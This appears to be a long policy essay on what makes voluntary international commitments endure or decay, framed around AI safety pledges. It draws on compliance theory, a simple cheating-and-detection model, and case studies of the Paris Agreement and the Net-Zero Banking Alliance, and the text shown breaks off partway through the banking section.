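# What makes voluntary international commitments on AI safety last or decay

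## Voluntary commitments and the ways they decay

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a state or company that carries no legal penalty for breaking it. Governments use such promises to cut emissions, restrain cyberattacks and share information about biological research. Since 2023, most international cooperation on artificial intelligence (AI) safety has taken this form, including the declarations of the AI summits and the pledges leading developers have made to governments. These commitments are a type of what lawyers call soft law, which covers international rules or pledges that guide behaviour without being legally binding.

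No court can enforce a voluntary international commitment, yet some last for decades while others lose their force within a year or two. Four features might help predict which will last: whether a standing institution oversees the commitment, whether anyone other than the party that made it checks compliance, whether participants report on a fixed schedule, and how quickly participants come and go. Political scientists and international lawyers have long debated why states keep promises at all, in a debate that predates AI commitments.

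### Why states and companies avoid binding themselves

Informal agreements are the most common form of international cooperation and the least studied, according to *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (Lipson, 1991). Governments choose them to avoid a formal, visible national pledge and the politics of ratification, to reach agreement quickly and quietly, and to remain free to change or renounce the deal later. A treaty makes a promise more credible by publicly staking the state's reputation on it. An informal agreement stakes less, which makes it more attractive to governments but also less credible. Governments use informal agreements for major issues too, as Washington and Moscow did to end the Cuban missile crisis.

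Lipson follows one such promise through its first four years. The US Senate never ratified SALT II, a US-Soviet treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, but in March 1981 the State Department announced that the United States would not undercut it if the Soviet Union did the same. President Reagan did not endorse this policy himself until May 1982, and he kept criticizing the treaty and left it unclear which parts the United States would observe. In June 1985 he renewed the promise while accusing the Soviets of violations, and in 1986 he gave it up. Neither making the promise nor dropping it required a vote in Congress.

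Guzman finds the preference for weak forms puzzling. International law offers few ways to enforce promises, so states that want to be believed should make their promises as credible as they can. Yet they often choose soft law and leave out monitoring and dispute resolution. Politics inside governments may partly explain this. Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, argues that states also turn to informal bodies when domestic constraints prevent them from creating formal ones, or when independent negotiators want to keep their autonomy. When states disagree about how formal to be, power helps determine whose preference wins. If Roger is right, a weak legal form is poor evidence of weak intentions. However, a weak form makes the promise depend on the officials in office, and their successors may not share their commitment to it.

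Companies also often make voluntary commitments to avoid something worse. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, give an example from the steel trade. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) prohibited import quotas, so lawyers in the Nixon administration invented the "voluntary restraint agreement", under which Japanese producers limited their own sales to the United States. The United States imposed no quota, but the producers might well have expected one if they had not volunteered. A pledge like that depends on the threat behind it, so it would probably weaken once the threat recedes.

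### Obligation, precision and delegation

Arrangements described as "non-binding" vary widely. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) distinguishes three dimensions along which an arrangement can be more or less law-like. Obligation is the extent to which a rule legally binds those who accept it. Precision is how unambiguously the rule defines the conduct it requires, authorizes or forbids. Delegation is the extent to which states empower third parties, such as courts, arbitrators or administrative bodies, to settle disputes, interpret rules in particular cases and sometimes make new ones. Each dimension can vary independently of the others, as the paper's ratings of some well-known arrangements illustrate.

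| Arrangement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization rules on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances (1987) | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | High | Low | Low |
| Agenda 21, the UN sustainable development plan (1992) | Low | High | Moderate |
| European High Commissioner on National Minorities | Low | Low | Moderate |
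| Helsinki Final Act on European security and human rights (1975) | Low | High | Low |
| Group of 7 | Low | Low | Low |

Voluntary commitments belong in the last four rows. They are low on obligation by definition, but they can still be precise and have an organization behind them. States choose these positions with care. The signatories of the Helsinki Final Act specified that it could not be registered with the United Nations, which signalled that they did not regard it as an agreement under international law. Binding instruments can be soft in other ways. The articles of the International Monetary Fund require members only to "endeavor" to adopt certain economic policies, and most arms control treaties let a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests.

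Precision matters most when little authority to interpret a commitment is delegated to third parties. A domestic court can define a vague standard such as "due care" case by case. Internationally, as Abbott and colleagues point out, the actors a vague norm is supposed to govern are usually the ones who interpret it, and some provisions are so general that nobody can assess compliance. A company that promises to manage "severe" risks and decides for itself what counts as severe is likewise interpreting its own commitment.

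### Five forms of decay

Decay is the loss of a commitment's force over time, and it takes five forms. In exit, a participant formally leaves, as the United States did when Reagan renounced his promise on SALT II. In lapse, a participant stays in name but stops reporting or doing what it promised. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of its members had fully met their duty to report their consumption of ozone-damaging chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs).

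Dilution means rewriting the text to demand less. Google's 2018 AI principles ruled out building AI for weapons, but the company removed that passage in 2025. Breach means breaking a promise that is still in force. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, but the Soviet Union built one near Krasnoyarsk, some 700 kilometres from the nearest border and pointing across Siberia. Dormancy means an institution exists on paper but does little or nothing. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva kept holding sessions for more than two decades after 1996 without negotiating a treaty.

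Counting only departures would miss much of this decay. Departures tend to make news, but missing reports rarely do, and a company can present a weakened policy as a routine update. One form of decay can also take the place of another, because participants have little reason to break a pledge they are allowed to rewrite, or to leave if they can stop reporting without consequence.

### Measuring the four predictors

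Institutionalization means giving a commitment a standing body, staff, a budget, rules and scheduled meetings. The simplest measure is to count how many of these five a commitment has. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of proposals for governing AI, sorts existing bodies into categories that form a rougher scale, from formal organizations with a founding document, such as the World Health Organization, through small secretariats that support a single treaty, to informal groupings such as the G7 and G20. The review also describes a trend in US policy from treaties towards non-binding agreements, so new AI bodies may well start near the informal end.

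Verification is checking by someone other than the promiser, so a company's account of its own conduct does not count, however detailed. Verification varies in who checks, what they have access to, and how long a breach could go on before they found it. There is precedent for coding such features systematically. In *Information and International Agreements*, Raustiala (2010) built a dataset of nearly 200 treaties to study how they provide information about performance.

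Periodic reporting means that participants are expected to report on their own actions at fixed intervals. It is measured by how often reports are due and whether they are public. The share of due reports that participants submit is instead an outcome, because a missing report is a lapse.

Participation churn is the rate at which participants join, leave, return or fall silent. It is the number of these events in a year divided by the membership at the start of that year. A group of 40 that gains four new members, loses three, regains one and stops hearing from two has a churn of 10/40, or 25 percent. Each type of event needs its own column, because the group would have the same churn whether it gained ten members or lost ten.

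Using churn to predict decay risks circularity, because exit is itself a form of decay. Abbott and colleagues faced a similar problem and left compliance out of their definition of legalization; otherwise nobody could ask whether legalization improves compliance. Similarly, churn can be measured over an early period and decay over a later one. Early departures might then predict a group's collapse without being part of that collapse by definition.

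### Two theories of compliance

Chayes and Chayes explicitly assume that states have a general propensity to comply. They doubt that anyone could prove or refute this, because they see no clear way to weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. But they give three reasons to find it plausible. First, bureaucracies follow established rules because doing so takes less effort than weighing the pros and cons each time. Second, states negotiate agreements at length, with many agencies and interests at the table, so the result usually reflects what they want. Third, states feel obliged to honour what they have signed.

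On this view, known as the managerial theory, states rarely violate agreements wilfully, and most failures have other causes. The text may be ambiguous, so that both sides can defend their reading of it. A government may lack the money, expertise or administrative reach to deliver. Or the promised change may take time. The missing Montreal Protocol reports fit the second explanation, since most of the states that failed to report were developing countries that could not collect the data without technical help. The proposed remedies are therefore better procedures for resolving disputes, technical and financial assistance, and enough transparency that a state has to explain itself. Chayes and Chayes reserve coercion for egregious cases. They argue that even in the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar, persuasion was largely responsible for the outcome. The treaty stayed in force throughout that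 dispute. The Soviets claimed for years that the radar tracked objects in space, but the Americans kept raising the issue and tied it to progress on future agreements, and the Soviets eventually admitted the breach and agreed to eliminate the installation.

The theory is about treaties, and its reasons apply only partly to voluntary pledges. The legal norm that states must keep their agreements does not cover a pledge designed to be legally non-binding. A declaration drafted in a few weeks has not gone through the long bargaining that aligns a treaty with its members' interests. Still, Chayes and Chayes think non-binding texts can have an effect. They regard human rights instruments, including the Helsinki Final Act, as a catalyst for the revolutions of the 1980s in Eastern Europe and Latin America.

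Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high but dispute the conclusions drawn from it. They imagine a school board member who compares orchestras in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent. The orchestras in both districts make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music. States likewise choose which promises to make, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to be broken.

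The board member failed to control for difficulty. The equivalent for agreements is depth, or how far a commitment requires a participant to depart from what it would have done anyway. Nobody can observe what a state would have done anyway, so Downs and colleagues suggest estimating it from conditions at the time of signing or from the trend beforehand. By that standard, they find much arms control shallow. The SALT II treaty, for instance, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. They also consider the Montreal Protocol, a favourite example of the other side, shallow because most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before ratification.

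Downs and colleagues' enforcement theory is that deeper agreements need stronger punishment, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. In their illustrative model, two states each start with tariffs of 100 percent. An agreement to cut tariffs by 5 percent survives if a violation brings two periods of retaliation, but even permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37 percent. Trade history broadly fits this pattern. As the rules became more demanding, governments replaced the GATT's easily blocked dispute procedure with the World Trade Organization's nearly automatic one. The START agreement fits less well, because it cut strategic nuclear delivery vehicles by about 30 percent without enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues' only answer is that the Soviet system, against which one would measure the agreement's depth, no longer existed.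 They also concede that new technology, shifting prices and new ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute resolution and enforcement combined.

Both camps use the case of oil tankers. From 1954 states limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but nobody could easily check discharges in mid-ocean, and they ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 the International Maritime Organization, the UN shipping agency, began requiring separate ballast tanks on new tankers, which an inspector can see, and compliance came close to 100 percent. Chayes and Chayes stress that the new rule was easy to monitor. Downs and colleagues reply that ports could now turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, costing its operator about $20,000 a day. Because the 1978 rule made cheating both easier to spot and more expensive, the case cannot show which explanation is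 right.

Simmons, reviewing later research on treaty violation, reports that scholars have become less concerned with which school they belong to but still face the statistical problem that states do not ratify treaties at random. The methods for correcting for this are highly imperfect. Compliance can also understate what a treaty achieves, as the title of *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* suggests. A country that promises to cut pollution by 40 percent and cuts it by only 20 percent has broken its promise, but it has achieved more than a country that promises 5 percent and delivers it. A treaty can also fail despite full compliance. Chayes and Chayes note that members of the international whaling convention fully obeyed their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

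### Why the speed of detection should matter

A simple model shows how verification could sustain a promise. Suppose a participant earns R in each period while everyone keeps the promise. If it cheats, it earns a larger amount, T, for the k periods before the others notice. Cooperation then collapses, and it earns P, which is less than R, in every later period. The discount factor d measures how much the participant values the future. At d = 0.9, a dollar next period is worth 90 cents today.

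Keeping the promise for ever is worth R/(1 − d). Cheating is worth T(1 − d^k)/(1 − d) for the undetected stretch plus d^k × P/(1 − d) for everything after it. Setting the first at least equal to the second and rearranging gives the condition for keeping the promise:

d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.5. Since 0.9 to the sixth power is 0.53 and to the seventh 0.48, cooperation holds with a detection delay of six periods but fails at seven. Honesty is worth 30 in total, compared with 28.7 for cheating with a six-period delay and 30.9 with a seven-period delay. If competition raises the payoff from cheating to T = 9, the threshold rises to 0.75 and the longest tolerable delay drops to two periods. If a period is three months, a yearly inspection comes every four periods, which is soon enough in the first case but too slow in the second. Impatience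 also shortens the tolerable delay, to three periods when T is 5 and d is 0.8.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derives the same condition in continuous time and adds that lopsided deals are harder to sustain. Suppose T = 5, P = 1 and d = 0.9, as above, but one side earns 4 per period from cooperation and the other earns 2. The first side would stay honest with a delay of up to thirteen periods, but the second with a delay of only two, so the agreement holds only if the delay is at most two periods.

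Fearon's main complaint about models of this type is that they leave out the bargaining that must come before enforcement. The more states value the future, the easier a deal is to enforce, but the more reason they have to hold out for a better one. He also expects a selection effect, because states that expect monitoring to fail have no reason to bargain seriously. They might still sign with no intention of complying, and that possibility deserves some weight for voluntary pledges, where states give up little by signing.

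The model also assumes that all violations are deliberate and unmistakable once seen. It leaves out ambiguity and incapacity, which are central to the managerial theory, and what happens after a violation is detected. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which capped the size of warships, the United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged a response to the ones it knew about. The ABM Treaty, by contrast, outlived a flagrant breach. Real agreements do not automatically collapse when a violation is detected, and in a large group some members may go on cooperating because they still benefit on balance.

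The model also leaves out public ways of abandoning a promise, since its parties can do so only by cheating in secret. This omission matters more for voluntary commitments than for treaties, because a company or government can usually announce that it is leaving a voluntary pledge or publish a weaker version, and neither takes an inspector to detect. Verification should therefore help most against hidden breaches and much less against exit and dilution, unless publicly abandoning a pledge carries some other penalty.

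## The Paris Agreement: national climate pledges under regular review

The Paris Agreement of 2015 is a large test of whether self-chosen promises can last. Nearly every country belongs to it. Under a design known as pledge and review, each country sets its own target for cutting greenhouse gas emissions, and all the targets go through review on a shared timetable. The agreement is a treaty, so it is not soft law as a whole, but the targets are voluntary commitments because a government faces no legal penalty for missing its own.

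### Binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol

Governments had already tried legally binding emission limits in the Kyoto Protocol, adopted in 1997 under the same parent treaty as the Paris Agreement, the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). The limits applied to developed countries for 2008 to 2012, and Kyoto's compliance committee had an enforcement branch. A country that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30 percent of that excess.

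Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada had agreed to bring its emissions 6 percent below their 1990 level, but by 2009 they were roughly 17 percent above it. In December 2011 its government gave notice that it would leave the protocol. The environment minister, Peter Kent, put the cost of complying at 14 billion Canadian dollars. The exit took effect on 15 December 2012, about two weeks before the end of the period the target covered. The protocol allowed any member to leave on a year's notice, so Canada broke no rule and never faced the penalty for missing its target.

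Exits like this one also make a treaty's compliance record look better, because countries that leave are not counted. *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) found that all 36 countries that participated fully met their limits, nine of them with the help of emission credits from elsewhere. Canada was not among the 36, and neither was the United States, which never ratified the treaty. Japan, Russia and New Zealand then declined to take on targets for a second period, from 2013 to 2020. The amendment that created that period did not enter into force until the period's last day.

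### How the Paris cycle works

The Paris Agreement legally requires each member, or party, to submit a climate plan called a nationally determined contribution (NDC) every five years. The government chooses the target, the base year and the sectors the plan covers. It must then pursue domestic measures aimed at meeting the target, but it has no legal duty to meet it. The treaty also says that each plan will go further than the last.

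The agreement allows a party to revise its plan early in order to raise its ambition, and lawyers have disagreed about whether that wording rules out a weaker plan. In December 2020, Brazil diluted its target without changing the headline percentage. It kept its promise to cut emissions to 43 percent below their 2005 level by 2030, but it raised its estimate of what it had emitted in 2005. This increased its allowance for 2030 from about 1.2 billion tonnes to about 1.6 billion. Outside analysts noticed, and a later government restored the original level in 2023.

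Parties must also submit a biennial transparency report on their emissions and their progress towards their targets. The least developed countries and small island states may do so at their discretion, according to UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports*. Experts from other countries then review each report, and other governments can question the party in a group session. This verification is limited, because the reviewers check a government's accounts against common reporting rules but are not allowed to judge whether its target is adequate.

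Every five years the parties assess their collective progress in a global stocktake, which does not grade individual countries. The first ended in Dubai in 2023, and governments were supposed to draw on it for their next plans, due in February 2025. The following plans are due in February 2030, after a second stocktake. A compliance committee writes to governments that miss deadlines for submitting documents and offers help, but it does not pursue missed emission targets. UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026) describes the committee as "non-adversarial and non-punitive".

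The reports arrive slowly. UNFCCC's *2025 Synthesis Report of Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025) notes that the first ones, due at the end of 2024, contained data only up to 2022. At that pace, the report showing whether a country met its 2030 target will be due in December 2032, almost three years after the country should have submitted its next plan. Developed countries publish annual emissions figures somewhat sooner. The delay matters less than it would in the simple model of cheating and detection, because detection has no set consequence under Paris. Faster reporting would change little unless voters, courts or other governments reacted to it.

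However, Paris scores as high as a commitment can on institutionalization. It has a standing body, rules and an annual conference of the parties (COP), and it shares a permanent secretariat and a budget with the UNFCCC.

### Late plans and late reports

Almost every government missed the 10 February 2025 deadline for its new climate plan. Counts of those that met it range from 10 of 195 parties (Reccessary, *95% of countries miss UN deadline to submit 2035 climate pledges*, 2025) to 13 (C2ES, *How The Global Stocktake Informs New National Climate Plans*, 2025) and 15 (IISD, *15 of 195 Parties to Paris Agreement Meet Deadline*, 2025). IISD cites an estimate by the news site Carbon Brief that the latecomers accounted for 83 percent of global emissions. Simon Stiell, the UN climate chief, played down the delay, saying a little more time would help make the plans "first-rate".

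The plans did come in over the next 21 months. UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025) found 64 by the end of September 2025, covering about 30 percent of global emissions. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) counted 128 by the end of December, covering about 78 percent. The compliance committee counted 149 in July 2026, and a draft decision from that year's climate conference, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), gives 167 as of 18 November.

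| Date | Parties with a new plan | Share of all parties |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2025 (deadline) | 10 to 15 | 5 to 8 percent |
| 30 September 2025 | 64 | 33 percent |
| 31 December 2025 | 128 | 66 percent |
| July 2026 | 149 | 77 percent |
| 18 November 2026 | 167 | 86 percent |

The annual conference seems to have worked better as a deadline than the official date in February. UNDP counted 53 submissions in November 2025 alone, when Brazil hosted COP30. *COP31 en Antalya* (Bethular 2026) reports that Argentina, one of two G20 members still without a new plan at the end of 2025, brought its target to COP31 in Turkey a year later. A minister who has to attend a summit has a reason to bring a pledge, and few people outside climate policy would have noticed a missed date in February.

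The compliance committee had less obvious influence. In 2025 it opened 208 cases over missing plans and reports, sent letters and allowed extra time for replies. Twelve countries ignored the committee's repeated questions about their missing plans, according to Changemakr Asia's *Quarter of countries still missing UN climate plans 18 months after deadline* (2026), and it invited them to its next meeting. Late countries still had targets, though. In July 2026 the committee confirmed that every party still had an applicable plan on the public register, including the 45 that had not produced a new one.

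Governments were more punctual with the transparency reports. *A First Look at Biennial Transparency Reports Under the Paris Agreement* (2025) found that 86 parties, or 44 percent, had submitted their first report by the deadline of 31 December 2024. The total reached 90 by 22 January 2025, according to UNFCCC's *90 Parties Submit First Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025), and 140 by November 2026, when expert teams had produced 112 reviews. Of the parties for which reporting is mandatory, 105 had met the requirements by July 2026 and 14 had not. The second round, due on 31 December 2026, will show whether governments continue to report.

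The missing reports and the late plans probably have different causes. Pingault and Martius (2025), in *Assessing the first Biennial Transparency Reports submitted to the UNFCCC*, found 90 reports outstanding in February 2025, all from countries that the UNFCCC does not class as industrialized. That fits the managerial theory that states often fail to comply because they lack staff, data or money. The theory explains the late plans poorly, because only two G7 members, the United States and the United Kingdom, published theirs on time, and the other five have officials who can write one. A new target commits ministries and industries for a decade, so governments had to settle domestic disputes before submitting one. Technical assistance can help countries produce the reports, but it can't settle those disputes.

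### The United States leaves, returns and leaves again

President Obama joined the Paris Agreement without a Senate vote, which was possible in part because its targets were not binding. His successor could therefore leave without a vote too. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would withdraw, but a party cannot give notice until three years after the agreement enters into force for it, and the exit takes effect a year after that. The United States left on 4 November 2020, the day after the election that Trump lost. President Biden brought it back on 19 February 2021, according to 21st Century Chronicle, so the first absence lasted 107 days. The exit clause delayed the departure long enough for voters to choose a president who would reverse it.

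The second exit was faster because the three-year wait was over. The formal record, the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025), dates the notice to 27 January 2025 and the withdrawal to 27 January 2026. The administration also abandoned the target that Biden's government had submitted in December 2024. That target was one of the few to arrive on time, so punctual reporting did not indicate whether the country would stay.

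This time Trump also ordered withdrawal from the UNFCCC itself, one of 66 international organizations and treaties covered by his order of 7 January 2026, according to WRI's *STATEMENT* (2026). The United Nations' *United States of America* (2026) records the formal notice on 27 February 2026, so the exit takes effect on 27 February 2027. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* reports that the United States is the first country to announce that it is leaving the convention.

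Leaving the UNFCCC, the Paris Agreement's parent treaty, makes it harder to return to the agreement, because a country must belong to the UNFCCC before it can join (EconoTimes, *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31*, 2026). Lawyers disagree about whether a US president could rejoin the UNFCCC without a new Senate vote. Democratic lawmakers nonetheless went to COP31 after winning control of Congress and promised that the United States would come back "with humility", according to Volcovici's *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* (2026). One of them, Yassamin Ansari, thought the United States would need a Democratic administration in 2029 to resume a leading role.

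The United States is the only country ever to have left the Paris Agreement, according to ESG Today's *U.S. Formally Exits the Paris Agreement (Again)*. Argentina had seemed the most likely to follow. Its government withdrew its negotiators from the 2024 conference and spoke of reconsidering its membership, but it stayed and set a new target. Excluding late ratifications and members that fell silent, there have been two departures and one return in ten years among some 195 parties, an annual turnover of about 0.15 percent. In the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, by contrast, the departure of a few large banks led many others to leave.

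The small number of withdrawals from the Paris Agreement is limited evidence of commitment. A government that dislikes the agreement gains little by leaving, because it can submit a modest target late and miss it without penalty. Canada faced a penalty under the Kyoto Protocol that it could escape by withdrawing. The United States faced no penalty under the Paris Agreement but still left, which suggests that domestic politics can lead a country to withdraw even when membership places almost no burden on it.

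A count of members also leaves out differences in their emissions and funding. The United States emits more than a tenth of the world's greenhouse gases and typically provides 22 percent of the UNFCCC secretariat's budget, according to Dawn. After the second US withdrawal, the businessman Michael Bloomberg's foundation offered to cover the gap. A regime with a secretariat can look for another donor, but relying on one member for so much of its money is a weakness that a count of staff and meetings would miss.

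### Whether review changes what governments do

The submission record shows that governments take part in the review. It is harder to tell whether the review leads them to cut emissions, because nearly all countries joined the agreement at about the same time, leaving few non-members to compare them with.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) tested the effect of review in a laboratory experiment, reported in *An Experimental Investigation into "Pledge and Review" in Climate Negotiations*. Groups of participants played for real money in a game that represented the effort to avoid dangerous climate change. Each group chose a collective target, then its members announced individual pledges and decided how much to contribute. Only some groups had a review process, so comparing them with the others isolates its effect. Groups with review set higher targets and pledged more, but their contributions barely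 differed from those of groups without it.

This result is discouraging, and random assignment to review makes it fairly credible. But the game differs greatly from climate diplomacy because the players had no voters, courts or newspapers at home to hold them to their word. If review works on governments, it probably works through that domestic pressure.

Victor, Lumkowsky and Dannenberg (2022), in *Determining the Credibility of Commitments in International Climate Policy*, surveyed more than 800 diplomatic and scientific experts on how ambitious countries' pledges were and how likely those countries were to fulfil them. The experts rated the countries with the boldest pledges, above all those in Europe, as the most credible, even though easier pledges might be expected to be more believable. Countries with strong political institutions also tended to be more credible.

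This complicates Downs and colleagues' argument that high compliance often means shallow promises. Countries with stable, capable governments may both promise more and deliver more. But the survey measured expectations rather than emissions, and it took place before the second US withdrawal. It also provides little evidence of what the review process contributes, since good institutions might have produced the same policies without it.

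Dannenberg, Lumkowsky and colleagues (2023) looked at that contribution more directly in *Naming and Shaming as a Strategy for Enforcing the Paris Agreement*, again relying on the judgement of climate policy experts. The experts thought public criticism of a country's performance worked best in countries with high-quality political institutions, strong public concern about climate change, and ambitious, credible pledges, and they expected much less from it elsewhere. Shaming is thus most useful against governments that were already likely to perform well, and the paper treats it as only the beginning of an enforcement strategy.

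Another difficulty is that the official Paris process does very little shaming. In *Understanding Pledge and Review*, Raiser, Çalı and Flachsland (2022) looked for lessons in comparable review systems from other fields, before any party had filed a Paris transparency report. Such systems, including self-reporting under human rights treaties, can give outside groups official material they can use to press a government. In climate policy, much of the blunt assessment comes from groups such as Climate Action Tracker, an independent research project that rates national targets and policies. These groups can make criticisms that official reviewers are not allowed to make, but they depend on governments to publish usable data.

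### Emissions since 2015

Global emissions have grown more slowly since the Paris Agreement. They rose by an average of 1.7 percent a year from 1990 to 2015 and have risen by 0.8 percent a year since 2016, according to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) figures in Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Emissions were 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025 and would have been about 9 percent higher if the earlier rate had continued.

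Emissions departed from their earlier trend, a comparison Downs and colleagues use as one test of depth, but the agreement did not necessarily cause the change. Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries became far cheaper over the same decade, and the pandemic and slower growth in China also held emissions down. Paris may have encouraged some of the investment that lowered those prices, but we cannot observe what would have happened without the agreement.

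The targets themselves are a clearer measure of what governments have promised. UNEP calculates that fully implementing current pledges would cut emissions by 11 to 15 percent between 2025 and 2035, while the pathway with the smallest possible overshoot of the 1.5°C limit requires 45 percent. Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026) reports that a separate UN assessment of 154 national plans puts the cut at 6 percent by 2035, or 9 percent if countries also meet their conditional targets. The two assessments use different base years, but both find a large shortfall.

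The five-year cycle has not made the pledges much more demanding so far. The International Energy Agency's *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions* (2026) finds that the new plans imply no faster yearly cuts than the previous plans, which set targets for 2030. Governments can meet the expectation of progress by setting a lower emissions target for a later year, even when the pace of cuts stays the same.

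Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.7°C of warming by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if governments meet all their targets for 2030 and 2035. Meeting the targets would therefore reduce global warming by only a tenth of a degree more than current policies would. Even so, UNEP (2025) found that the G20 countries were collectively off track for their 2030 targets. Better compliance would help, but most of the gap to 1.5°C would remain even if every government met its targets, because the targets themselves are too weak.

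The same split between procedure and substance appeared at COP31 in November 2026. Countries failed to agree on the conference's main declaration, for the first time since the Copenhagen summit of 2009, according to MercoPress' *COP31 ends without a major climate deal amid divisions over fossil fuels* (2026). The European Union, the United Kingdom and several vulnerable countries rejected a text that lacked clear language on curbing fossil fuels. Delegates still adopted many procedural and technical decisions, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), and the timetable for plans and reports stayed in place.

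The US exit explains only a small part of the shortfall. Climate Action Tracker estimates that removing the American 2035 and net-zero targets adds 0.06 to 0.07°C to projected warming by the end of the century. That is a serious effect for one country's decision, but the world would be heading well past 1.5°C even if the United States had stayed and kept its promises.

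## The Net-Zero Banking Alliance: how members' departures ended a pledge

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance was a group of banks that promised to align their lending and investment with net-zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. It adopted the goals of the Paris Agreement, which almost no country has left. The alliance began in April 2021 with 43 members and grew to 145. It had a secretariat, deadlines and regular reports, but it closed in October 2025 after many of its largest members had quit.

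### What the banks promised

The pledge mainly concerned financed emissions, which come from the companies and projects a bank lends to or invests in. The UN Environment Programme's finance initiative (UNEP FI), which hosted the alliance, set out the terms in its announcement, *43 banks launch net zero banking alliance*. A bank had 18 months from joining to set targets for 2030 or sooner, starting with the sectors where it financed the most emissions. Within 36 months of joining, its targets had to cover all or most of nine carbon-intensive sectors, including oil and gas, steel and agriculture. It also had to publish its emissions every year and, within a year of setting targets, a transition plan for meeting them.

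UNEP FI supplied the secretariat, and a steering group of member banks led the alliance. Every two years the alliance published an in-depth report on members' progress, according to UNEP FI's *NZBA Progress Update 2023* (2023). New target-setting rules needed two-thirds of the votes cast, with more than half of the members voting. In March 2024, UNEP FI (2024) announced that members had voted to make the pledge stricter. Targets would also cover the emissions of clients that banks help to issue shares and bonds, and the banks most affected had until November 2025 to comply.

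Verification was weaker. Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez's *Business as Usual* (2024) notes that members had to have a third party validate their targets, but only within four years of joining, so the earliest deadlines fell in April 2025. UNEP FI's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance 2024 Progress Report* (2024) acknowledges that the secretariat compiled the banks' survey answers without auditing them. Banks could also deviate from the required 1.5°C scenarios if they explained why, and several did. Even so, Sastry and colleagues rank the alliance among the strictest climate initiatives for banks.

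Members mostly met the deadlines. By the end of May 2024, 97 percent of the banks whose first targets were due had set them, and 65 percent of those whose transition plans were due had published them.

### From 43 members to closure

The founding banks had assets of $28.5 trillion, according to UNFCCC's *New Financial Alliance for Net Zero Emissions Launches* (2021). By late 2024, UNEP FI put members' assets at $74 trillion, or 41 percent of the world's banking assets. Goldman Sachs left in December, and by 9 January 2025 all six of the largest US banks had left, according to Argus Media's *US banks withdraw from global climate alliance* (2025). Morningstar DBRS's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance* (2025) traces the later departures country by country.

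| Date | Event | Members |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Launch | 43 |
| July 2021 | Ten more banks have joined | 53 |
| March 2024 | Members vote for stricter rules | More than 140 |
| Late 2024 | Peak membership | 145 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | The six largest US banks leave | |
| January to February 2025 | Large Canadian banks leave | |
| March 2025 | Japan's megabanks leave | |
| 15 April 2025 | Members vote for looser rules; Triodos leaves | More than 120 |
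| July to August 2025 | HSBC, Barclays and UBS leave | |
| 27 August 2025 | Activities pause and a vote on ending membership opens | |
| 3 October 2025 | The alliance announces the result and closes | 0 |

The April vote diluted the alliance's commitments. GTR's *Net Zero Banking Alliance backpedals on climate goals* reports that under the old guidelines banks "shall" set targets, while the new ones only recommended it. The temperature goal went from 1.5°C to "well below 2 degrees, striving for 1.5 degrees". Members also dropped the upcoming capital markets targets, according to BankTrack's *‘Net Zero banks’ turn their back on crucial 1.5ºC climate target* (2025). The alliance's chair put support for the changes at 90 percent and hoped they would attract more banks.

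Weakening the rules drove out a bank that wanted a demanding pledge and failed to keep banks that were uneasy about belonging at all. Triodos, a Dutch bank that specializes in sustainable lending, called the new rules "watered down" and left the same day. HSBC and Barclays were still members at the time of the vote but left within four months.

The alliance lost 18 members between October 2024 and July 2025, according to Trade Treasury Payments' *The domino effect of departures* (2025). That is about 12 percent of its peak membership in under a year, compared with annual turnover of about 0.15 percent in the Paris Agreement. High churn can also come from growth. In the alliance's first three months, churn was 23 percent because ten banks joined the original 43.

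### Politics, cost and the loss of large members

The timing of the US exits suggests that politics drove them. All six banks left after Donald Trump won the election in November 2024 and before he took office. Reuters' *UN-backed net-zero banking alliance ceases operations* (2025) notes that some US lawmakers had alleged that membership broke antitrust law. Their theory was that banks that set climate targets together are colluding against fossil fuel companies. In Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets*, Frances Sawyer of the consultancy Pleiades Strategy argues that even a weak case can deter a bank that fears being called before a hearing.

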